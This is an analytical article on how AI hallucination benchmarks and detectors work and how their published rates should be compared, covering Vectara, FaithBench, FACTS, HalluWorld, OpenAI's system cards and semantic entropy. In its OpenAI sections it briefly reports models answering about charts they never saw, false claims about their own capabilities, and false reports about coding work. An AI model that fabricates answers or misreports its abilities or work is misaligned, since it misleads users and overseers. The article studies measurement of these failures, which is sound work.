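For GPT-5.2, web search removed most of the bad references but barely reduced the share of claims that cited a real paper that didn't support them. Nearly half of its claims still had this problem, which a reader would miss by checking only that the paper existed. Fan and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because search gives a model titles and links, but many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models couldn't open.

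Opus did much better, perhaps because of the sources it chose rather than more careful reading. It cited encyclopedias and similar pages more often, while GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often. Claims from an encyclopedia are easier to get right and for the judge to confirm, but a researcher might prefer the papers.

In 2023, citations were already a poor indication of whether a sentence was supported. Min and colleagues found them on 36.0% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

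Reasoning before answering helped some models but not others. In law, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at the low setting, rose to 33.5% at medium and fell again to 25.7% at high. Opus stayed at about 45% at every setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. More reasoning also tended to produce longer answers with more references, which gives a model more chances to be wrong.

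### Later turns and obscure facts

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, and they counted how many of the bad references from the first turn reappeared later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (20%), while Opus repeated 10 of 256 (4%). Repeated references are therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise.

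Harder questions may explain more of it. The simulated user is instructed to ask specific, focused follow-ups, so later turns probably demand finer detail. In programming, where a conversation tends to narrow from "build this" to "fix this function", the hallucination rate fell from turn to turn. Asking a model the same follow-up questions in a fresh conversation would help separate the two explanations.

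Fan and colleagues tested the effect of obscurity more directly, with 350 short questions. Some concerned real but little-known things, such as the dimensions of a painting shown in a local gallery or the DOI (a permanent identifier) of a paper with six citations. Others used the same templates for paintings and papers that don't exist. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and make up answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models' training included just enough about the obscure items to prompt a guess. Models handled invented things less well when Jung and Gonen asked them what made-up terms meant, perhaps because a made-up term gives a model more to build an answer from than a question about a painting's dimensions does.

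## Vectara, FaithBench and FACTS: checking answers against a given document

People often give a model the document they want it to use. A company may ask for a summary of a contract, or it may use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up passages in the company's manuals and passes them to the model with a customer's question. In both cases the answer should keep to the text provided, so the evaluator should measure faithfulness rather than factuality. In an example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a passage states that water has a smell. A summary that repeats this claim is faithful even though the claim is false, while one that says "water is odorless" is unfaithful.

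### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, publicly ranks models by how faithfully they summarize a given passage. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage, to infer nothing, and to keep the summary to at most 20% of the passage's length. HHEM, a classifier Vectara built for this job, then scores the summary against the passage from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

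The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM flags. It excludes refusals, so a model could improve its rate by declining to summarize difficult articles. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, and its chart of the best 25 models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time.

The original test had 1,000 passages, many of them only a few hundred words long, and the best models had come to score almost equally well on it. In late 2025, Vectara replaced it with a test of 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are "high complexity". One is a page from a chip manual explaining which pins determine how a device starts.

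Hallucination rates rose on the new version, as Vectara had intended. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Google's much stronger Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and ranked outside the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

Longer articles generally produced higher rates, probably in part because HHEM gives one verdict per summary and a longer article allows a longer summary. If every claim had an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 10 claims would have about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 40 claims would have about a 33% chance.

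The leaderboard doesn't check whether a summary is good. A model that copied out the first sentence of every article would be perfectly faithful. Outsiders also can't rerun the test, because Vectara keeps the articles private to stop developers from tuning models to them. According to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a guide to the project's code, the current classifier, HHEM-2.3, is a closed commercial product. The leaderboard's results therefore depend heavily on HHEM's accuracy.

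### FaithBench

HHEM-2.1's F1 score on RAGTruth, an established set of labeled answers, was more than 30% higher than GPT-4's, according to Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*. FaithBench, also largely the work of Vectara's researchers, is a much harder test.

Bao and colleagues took summaries written by ten models from the old leaderboard and ran five detectors on them, including GPT-4o as a judge and HHEM-2.1-Open, the public version of the classifier. They kept a passage only if the detectors disagreed on at least seven of its ten summaries. After they removed passages that were garbled or full of sports jargon, 75 passages and 750 summaries remained.

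Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect phrases in the summaries, with two or three people reviewing each summary. They could label a phrase "unwanted", "benign" (unsupported, but true or sensible enough that a reader wouldn't mind) or "questionable" (people could reasonably differ). The worst label in a summary became the label for the whole summary.

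Even the specialists found this hard. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When the specialists worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. After they discussed their disagreements, which they did not have to settle, alpha rose to 0.75 for telling clean summaries from unwanted hallucinations. It was only 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category.

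What to do with the benign cases can change the order of the models. These are the shares of summaries that count as hallucinated under a narrow rule and a broad one:

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% | 77.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the small Llama model under the narrow rule and worse under the broad one. In about a fifth of Claude's summaries, the worst thing the annotators found was a benign addition. A reader who wants a helpful summary may not mind such additions, but a lawyer who needs to know exactly what a document contains probably will.

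The detectors did badly. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the hallucinated summaries that a detector catches and the sound ones that it passes, so guessing gets 50%. Bao and colleagues counted "unwanted" and "questionable" summaries as hallucinated:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| RAGAS (GPT-4o, checking the summary piece by piece) | 62.3% |
| o1-mini as judge | 61.2% |
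| GPT-4o as judge, simple prompt | 56.2% |
| HHEM-2.1 | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge, step-by-step prompt | 52.2% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.0% |

These figures understate the detectors' accuracy because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which five detectors disagreed. When those five split three to two, either two or three of them are right, so selecting for disagreement pulls their average accuracy toward 50%. The five included HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o with a simple prompt but not o1-mini or RAGAS, so the comparison favors o1-mini and RAGAS.

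A detector can also judge contested summaries poorly and still rank models fairly well. The ten models' order by unwanted hallucinations has a rank correlation of about 0.86 with their order on Vectara's old leaderboard. Vectara's ranking is therefore more trustworthy than HHEM's verdict on any one difficult summary.

### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding covers requests besides summaries. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1,719 prompts, half of them private. Each contains a document, a human-written request about it, and an instruction to rely only on the document. One prompt contains a study of pregnancies after age 40 and a request to summarize three kinds of complications.

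In FACTS Grounding, a response has to pass two checks. The first is whether it answers the request. If asked for the main reasons that revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could reply that "the company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports this reply, but it fails the check because it doesn't give the reasons. Neither Vectara's test nor FActScore has such a check. The second check is whether the document supports every claim in the response that needs support, and a single unsupported claim is enough to fail it.

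Language models act as judges for both checks. Jacovi and colleagues used three, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and averaged their scores because a model may favor its own output. To choose the grounding prompts, they tested seven templates on about 400 responses that people had labeled. With one template, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the human labels 84% of the time, but it passed 98% of the ungrounded responses. Its accuracy was still high because few responses were ungrounded. The template they chose for GPT-4o was less accurate, at 81%, but passed only 32% of the ungrounded responses. They selected it by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded responses.

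The second version keeps the prompts but has two new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, compared them with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published precision and recall imply these counts:

| Rater | Passed, out of 252 grounded | Passed, out of 68 ungrounded | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 252 | 0 | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 35 | 77% |
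| GPT-5 | 183 | 22 | 64% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed half of the ungrounded responses. Its pass rate is close to the human rate only because it also rejected 42 good responses. GPT-5 was better at catching bad responses but rejected more than a quarter of the good ones. The two judges' pass rates average 70%, about 8 points below the human rate, so scores on the leaderboard may be somewhat too low.

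Both judges are also ranked on the leaderboard, where they came second and third on Grounding. Those rankings may well be accurate, but using two judges instead of one only halves the effect of a model's preference for its own answers.

### The same models on several boards

Grounding is now one of four tests in the wider FACTS Leaderboard. Parametric asks short questions that the model must answer from memory, Search gives every model the same web search tool, and Multimodal asks about images. These are the scores of seven of the 15 models in December 2025, in percent:

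| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Multimodal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 39.9 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 41.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.9 | 41.5 | 45.9 |

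Knowing many facts (Parametric) and keeping to a given document (Grounding) are clearly different abilities. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is only about 0.28. OpenAI's o3 came fourth on Parametric and second to last on Grounding. GPT-5 mini scored 22 points higher than o3 on Grounding but 41 points lower on Parametric, where it could not reach a high accuracy because it abstained on 68% of the questions.

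Gemini 3 Pro has the best average, but its lead comes entirely from memory and search, and it did worse on Grounding than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lower Grounding score fits its mediocre result on Vectara's leaderboard, where a much weaker Gemini model came first. One plausible explanation is that a model that knows more or reasons at greater length tends to add background and draw conclusions, which Vectara's prompt forbids. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's benign additions in FaithBench are an example. But nobody seems to have checked whether Gemini 3 Pro's flagged summaries were of this kind, and the smaller model may simply have stayed closer to the article's wording.

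### When scores can be compared

Gemini 3 Pro failed 14% of the time on Vectara's test, 31% on FACTS Grounding and 62% on HalluHard without web search. Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by the origin of the errors, the types of error they distinguish and the unit they label. The origin can be natural (mistakes a model makes in ordinary use), semi-natural (conditions chosen to provoke mistakes) or synthetic (mistakes that someone inserts). Along similar lines, the three tests differ as follows:

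| | Vectara | FACTS Grounding | HalluHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarize an article | Answer a request about a document | Answer hard questions with citations, over three turns |
| What counts as a failure | The article doesn't support the summary | The document doesn't support a claim, or the response ignores the request | The source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support the claim |
| Unit | Summary | Response | Claim (whole response for code) |

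Belikova and Rykov, who write mainly about detectors, conclude that two scores are directly comparable only if the benchmarks have sufficiently similar definitions, units, labels, metrics and test items. The same applies to models' hallucination rates. Two models' rates can therefore be compared directly if they come from the same version of Vectara's leaderboard, but not if one comes from the old version and the other from the new.

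For the same text and detector, the score can depend on how much of a sentence the annotator marked. Suppose a document gives 1978 as the year a company was founded, and a summary describes it as "founded in 1987 in Leeds". A detector marks "1987". If the annotator marked the same span, the detector gets a perfect score. If the annotator marked the whole phrase, the detector scores 0 on exact matching. On character overlap, its precision is perfect but its recall is only 4/24, which gives an F1 of 0.29.

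Belikova and Rykov propose a looser metric, Span Coverage F1, which gives full credit for marking any part of the annotated phrase as long as the detector marks nothing outside it. They tried it on 154 texts that several people had annotated, treating one person's marks as the prediction and everyone else's combined as the reference. The average score was 0.75, compared with 0.07 for exact matching. They also tested an obvious loophole and found that marking a single character in each annotated phrase earns a perfect score while covering about 3% of the text that should be marked. They recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 together with a measure of overlap.

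### HalluWorld

FaithBench's annotators found that real documents are often ambiguous. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) instead applies its definition of hallucination to small artificial worlds in which a program can work out the correct answer. One is a grid of rooms with doors, fires and floods, and another consists of chess positions. The third, which is more realistic, uses records of a software agent working on a Linux computer. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions for this world from the changes in the files and also judged which were answerable, so the answer key is probably less reliable there than in chess.

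A model sees part of the world and answers questions about it. These are the error rates of GPT-5.5, the best model overall in all three worlds, on four kinds of question:

| Question | Grid | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| What is directly visible? | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| What did earlier observations show? | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| What caused this, or what will happen next? | 25.3% | 0.9% |
| Can the answer be known at all? | 0.1% | 23.1% |

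The model rarely misread the material it was given. In the grid, it was weak at cause and effect, including predicting which tiles a flood would reach. In the Linux records, its weakness was giving definite answers without enough evidence. A developer who had tested abstention only in the grid would have thought that problem was solved.

Extended reasoning had mixed effects. In the grid, it cut Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on visible facts from 3.7% to 1.7% but raised its error rate on cause and effect from 20.1% to 25.2%. In chess, it cut GPT-5.5's overall error rate from 48.3% to 0.3%. But models without extended reasoning had only 256 tokens for an answer, while the others had up to 16,000 for thinking, so the 256-token limit may explain some of the gap in chess.

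It is debatable whether all these errors are hallucinations. A model that miscounts the undefended pieces after a chess move has said something false about a fully specified world, which meets Liu and colleagues' definition, but most people would call this a chess mistake. Separate rates for each kind of question let readers leave out the kinds they don't consider relevant.

The layout of the information also mattered. GPT-4o's error rate was 6.8% when the grid was given as a list of objects and 13.6% when it was drawn in text characters.

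Some levels also contain a sign that contradicts what the model can see, and the rule is to trust direct observation. Even strong models sometimes believed the sign. Vectara's test judges answers only against the passage, so repeating the sign would have been correct there. Accurate notices could also increase errors. On one level about cause and effect, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 28.4% of the time without a notice board and 42.0% with a correct one.

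## OpenAI's published hallucination rates, 2025 to 2026

In the hallucination tests described so far, researchers wrote or selected the questions, so the rates don't show how often people get false answers in ordinary use. A company that runs a chatbot can estimate this better, because it has its customers' conversations. OpenAI published such a test when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and has reported hallucination results for several later models. But it has changed what it counts, so the figures can't be read as one series.

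### GPT-5 on everyday prompts

For GPT-5, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models browse the web. A judge, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each response and looked for major and minor errors. The first three columns below come from *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in OpenAI's system card. The last column is calculated from the first and third, assuming every claim is either correct or wrong.

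| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower error rate on claims and 78% fewer responses with a major error. It made nearly as many correct claims per response as o3, so making fewer claims doesn't explain most of the improvement, though it may explain a little of gpt-5-main's lead over GPT-4o.

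In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the same model got only about 1% of its claims wrong on the LongFact and FActScore prompts, but OpenAI checked those answers differently.

### Checking the judge

To validate the judge, OpenAI had people independently assess the claims it had extracted. Their assessments matched the judge's on 75% of the claims. Manual inspection of the disagreements found that the judge "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans", which OpenAI took as a reason to trust it.

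That is plausible, because checking facts is tedious and people miss things. Wei, Yang and colleagues made a similar argument for SAFE, their automatic checker, after siding with it in 76 of 100 disagreements with human annotators. If OpenAI's judge were right in the same share of its disagreements, it would be right on 75% + 0.76 × 25%, or 94%, of the claims. But this assumes that the judge and the people were always correct when they agreed.

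OpenAI doesn't report how many disagreements it examined or how often it sided with the judge. It also doesn't identify the inspectors or say whether they knew which verdict was the judge's. An inspector who knew might well favor the judge's verdict, especially if it came with links to web pages and the human verdict didn't.

The 75% agreement rate is also strangely low. In the table, the judge found errors in at most 12.9% of any model's claims. So in an ordinary sample of those claims, errors that only the judge saw could account for at most 12.9 of the 25 points of disagreement. The other 12 or more would be claims that people marked as wrong and the judge passed. Either people raised many false alarms or, more likely, the sample contained far more errors than ordinary output does. In the second case, the 75% is weak evidence of how well the judge does on ordinary output.

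Inspecting disagreements between the judge and the people can't reveal errors that both missed. The people saw only the claims that the judge had extracted, so they never saw a false statement it skipped. A mistake repeated on many websites or an outdated drug dose on a respectable page could mislead both. Neither checked for important facts that the response left out. To estimate how many errors both missed, OpenAI could have had specialists read some whole responses and check a random sample of the claims on which the judge and the people agreed.

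Missed errors make the published rates too low, but they don't necessarily distort the comparison between models. If the judge misses a third of every model's errors, gpt-5-thinking's rate is still 65% lower than o3's. The comparison favors better models if their mistakes are subtler and the judge misses more of them, which seems quite possible. So 4.5% shouldn't be treated as gpt-5-thinking's true rate, but the conclusion that gpt-5-thinking improved a lot on o3 is fairly safe.

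### From claims to responses

A rate per claim and a rate per response can look very different for the same answers. If a response has n claims and each has an independent probability p of being wrong, then:

share of responses with at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 20 claims, each wrong 1% of the time, this is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Counting only major errors brings it down again. If one error in five is major, p falls to 0.2%:

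| Claims per response | Responses with any error (1% of claims) | Responses with a major error (0.2% of claims) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.5% |

In practice, errors aren't independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the person's job, birthplace and dates wrong. If a model writes 100 responses with 20 claims each and 1% of all the claims are wrong, the 20 wrong claims could all be in one response or be spread over 20, so the share of responses with an error could be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

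For gpt-5-thinking, which made about 7.5 claims per response, the formula predicts that 29% of responses contain an error. OpenAI's figure of 4.8% is much lower, mostly because it excludes minor errors, though clustering of errors in the same responses may also contribute. Neither published rate measures how often a response contains any error, including minor ones.

### GPT-5.2

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported the same two measures for GPT-5.2, again on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine, a news site, gives the values below for the December test. The first row repeats the August result for comparison:

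| Model | Test | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between August and December, GPT-5's claim rate fell by three quarters while its response rate rose by half, probably because the test changed. OpenAI notes that it tests the latest versions of its older models, but an update to the model would not easily explain why the two rates moved in opposite directions.

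If 1.1% of claims are wrong and 7.3% of responses contain a major error, responses must average at least 6.6 claims, even if every error is major and no two are in the same response. If only one error in five is major, the average must be about 34 claims. So the judge probably extracted many more claims per response than in August, because the answers were longer or because it split them more finely. It may instead have used a different threshold for major errors.

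OpenAI described the GPT-5.2 results in two ways on the same day. In the system card, it called the model "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the launch post, announced that responses with errors were 30% less common. That comparison is with GPT-5.1, which had done worse than GPT-5. Compared with GPT-5, the card's rate of responses with a major error fell by only 21%. The 30% also applies only when the models can search the web:

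| Share of answers with errors | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| With search | 8.8% | 6.1% |
| Without search | 12.7% | 12.0% |

The launch post's label, "ChatGPT answers without errors", probably means "without major errors". GPT-5.1's 8.8% is identical to its rate for major errors in the card, and a count that included minor errors should be higher. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* followed the label's literal wording and reported the share of responses with at least one error.

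With browsing, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, finance and current news. The rate is almost certainly a share of claims. The same model had a rate of 35.6% in law on HalluHard, also with web search, but that test is much harder and stricter, so the results are compatible. At rates below 1%, the judge's own mistakes matter a lot, because wrongly flagging one true claim in 200 would alone add half a percentage point.

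OpenAI also reports some invented answers under "deception" instead of "hallucinations". In one test, it removed the images from questions about scientific charts and checked whether the model answered anyway. GPT-5.2 did so 88.8% of the time when the prompt had strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", and 54% of the time when the requirements were looser. GPT-5.1 did so about 34% of the time in both cases. Answers about a chart the model never saw are hallucinations by most definitions, but the 0.8% figure doesn't include them.

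### Harder prompts in 2026

By August 2026, OpenAI was choosing prompts on which its models were especially likely to fail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an update to ChatGPT, describes three sets of prompts: one representing conversations that depend heavily on facts, one of conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The share of responses counted as wrong now includes those with any factual error, not only major ones. Harder prompts and the broader count both raise the rates, so a higher figure than in 2025 wouldn't mean that the models had got worse.

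OpenAI warns that these rates don't reflect how common errors are in ChatGPT. It puts more weight on the comparison with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that the update replaced. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. GPT-5.6 Luna's were over 60% lower on the high-stakes questions and about 30% lower on the others.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The hallucination section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers only conversations in which users flagged an error. It measures whether the new response contains any factual error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones, with the largest gains at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI again warns against reading the absolute rates as production rates. Its October update, *GPT-6 Sol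 and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also has a section on flagged cases.

Flagged conversations are a good source of failures, but testing on them can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an older model and a newer one each get 5 out of 100 questions wrong, and only 2 of those questions are the same. On a test made from the older model's five failures, the older model would have an error rate of 100% and the newer one 40%, although they are equally accurate. The comparison is fairer if the flagged answers came from a third model that is older than both. OpenAI says only that they came from "prior models". Users also flag only the mistakes they notice, so the set probably contains few of the convincing errors that do the most damage.

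### Astra's 4.2%

OpenAI also lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" in a results table in Astra's launch post, with a rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers could easily take the 4.2% to be the share of Astra's answers, or of its factual claims, that are false.

Astra's 4.2% probably measures something narrower: misleading claims that the model makes about its own capabilities. An example might be promising to send an email when it has no access to email. The row is in the alignment part of the table, next to tests of whether the model evades restrictions, and the accompanying text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of such claims. OpenAI writes that Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make them, and 12.2 / 4.2 is 2.9. Two related tests in the system card, on false reports about coding work and on a broken search tool, have ratios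 of 4 and 10, so they don't fit. OpenAI never states that the 4.2% comes from the capability test, but the match is hard to explain otherwise. If so, the figure doesn't measure how often Astra gets a date or a drug dose wrong.

The figure also changed after publication, according to archived copies of the post that Forlini compared for *Fortune*. The rates were 4.2% and 12.2% from 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. Eastern time on September 3. By 5:20 p.m. they were 2% and 9.4%, which increased the advantage from threefold to nearly fivefold. OpenAI had restored the original numbers by the following evening.

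An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark went up, so not every change to the post favored OpenAI.

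Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more critical. They pointed out that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that better numbers help its marketing. They also complained that the system card gives "barely any details" about the hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

Knowing the number of items would help to test OpenAI's explanation. With 100 items, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could easily produce a rate of 2% on another run. With 1,000 items, the standard error is about 0.6 points, and a drop to 2% would suggest that something other than chance had changed. Both models' rates also fell by similar amounts, 2.2 and 2.8 points, as might happen if the test or the judge had changed, but two models are too few to be sure. Astra led clearly in both versions. However, OpenAI describes its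 noise as "a few percentage points", so it has little basis for publishing a 4.2% rate to one decimal place without a margin of error.

### Before comparing two rates

A reader first needs to know what each percentage is a share of and which errors it includes. OpenAI's figures differ on both:

| Figure | Prompts | Share of | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 4.5%; GPT-5.2, 0.8% | Like ordinary ChatGPT use | Claims | Any factual error |
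| GPT-5, 4.8%; GPT-5.2, 5.8% | Like ordinary ChatGPT use | Responses | A major factual error |
| GPT-5.6 system card, August 2026 | Factual, flagged and high-stakes | Claims and responses | Any factual error |
| GPT-6 Astra system card | Flagged by users | Responses | Any factual error, or the flagged one |
| GPT-6 Astra launch post, 4.2% | Not described | Not stated | Probably false claims about its own capabilities |

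Two figures from the same row may not be comparable, as GPT-5's change between August and December shows. To compare them, the reader also needs to know which judge checked the answers, how finely it split them and how many it checked. Web search can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-5.2 had errors in 12.0% of answers without search and 6.1% with it, while GPT-5.1 with search had errors in 8.8%.

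Hallucination rates also depend on reasoning effort. OpenAI ran the GPT-5.2 test at the maximum setting, which many users never choose. According to a note under the Astra results, scores are "the maximum at any effort", which for a hallucination rate presumably means the lowest rate at any setting.

A model's name may not be enough to identify which version a figure describes. In August 2026, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but kept the July version in its coding and work products. The 60% improvement over GPT-5.5 Instant is for the August version, while the 12.2% in Astra's launch post is for the July version.

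## Semantic entropy: testing the methods that detect hallucinations

The checks described so far all need something to compare an answer with, such as a reference answer, a document or the web. Someone who asks a chatbot a new question often has none of these. Researchers have therefore built detectors that use the model's own behavior to estimate whether an answer is wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents one of the best-known detectors. It has the model answer the same question several times and measures semantic entropy, which is how much the meaning varies across the answers.

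### Ten answers to one question

The model first answers the question ten times, at a setting that lets it pick less probable words. A second model, GPT-3.5 in the original study, then compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, which means that if either one is true, the other must be true as well. As replies to a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together. The last step is to compute the entropy over the groups:

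entropy = −(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + …)

Here p1 is the share of the answers in the first group, p2 the share in the second, and so on. Suppose the question is which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Seven answers name KRAS G12C, which is correct, two name KRAS G12D and one names EGFR:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural ones. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30. (This is the version that counts answers. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and the two perform about equally well.)

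Without the grouping step, a model that gave one correct answer in ten different wordings would look very unsure.

Semantic entropy can catch arbitrary errors, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. For example, a model that doesn't know the target of a drug may name a different protein each time. But a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in all ten answers. They form a single group with an entropy of 0, just as ten correct answers would. Farquhar and colleagues say the method can't detect errors of this kind.

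The grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a LLaMA 2 model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year alone doesn't entail the exact date, so the answers went into separate groups and the detector flagged a correct answer.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each one three more times. The average entropy over the six questions picked out false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of the procedure's mistakes came from badly aimed questions.

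### AUROC

To compare detectors, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score from the detector than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector gets 1, and random scores get 0.5. Here is an invented test with five answers:

| Answer | Sizes of the groups | Entropy | Correct? |
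|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 9, 1 | 0.33 | Yes |
| C | 7, 3 | 0.61 | No |
| D | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | Yes |
| E | 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.47 | No |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers with each of the three correct ones gives six pairs. E scores higher than all three correct answers, and C scores higher than A and B but lower than D. The detector gets five of the six pairs right, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Researchers can conveniently compute AUROC without choosing a threshold, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a user would get at any particular threshold.

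In the original study, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping step, 0.698 for asking the model to judge its own answer, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. These results are now dated, since the models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and an early Mistral.

Farquhar and colleagues infer that arbitrary errors were a main kind of error at the time, because the trained classifier could in principle detect other kinds too but did worse than semantic entropy. This inference may overestimate the classifier, which was trained on only 400 questions from each set.

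### The effect of one wrong label

An AUROC depends on the labels as much as on the detector. Suppose someone labelling the five answers above mistakenly marks D as wrong. The wrong answers are now C, D and E, which all score higher than A and B, so the AUROC rises to 1. If A is mistakenly marked as wrong instead, the AUROC falls to 0.5, even though the detector's scores are the same in both cases.

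For free-form answers, a person or a program has to produce these labels. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each sentence-length answer with the reference answer. They checked its labels against human judgment, and GPT-4 did best of the methods they tried. Many other studies have used ROUGE, which counts shared words. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examined how using ROUGE affects the results.

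They used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference. Following earlier work, they counted an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L F1 was below 0.3. This rule is very hard on full sentences. If the reference is a single word and an answer of n words contains it, precision is 1/n and recall is 1, so:

F1 = 2 / (n + 1)

Any such answer with six or more words therefore counts as a hallucination. "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores 0.15 against the reference "1813". The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against "24 episodes" and counts as correct.

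Three volunteers labeled 200 of Mistral 7B's answers to real Google queries, and Janiak and colleagues compared the result with the ROUGE labels and with those of a judge, GPT-4o mini, which had the reference answers. The published precision, recall and agreement imply these counts:

| Source of labels | Wrong answers marked wrong, out of 70 | Correct answers marked wrong, out of 130 |
|---|---|---|
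| ROUGE-L | 67 | 100 |
| Judge | 67 | 24 |

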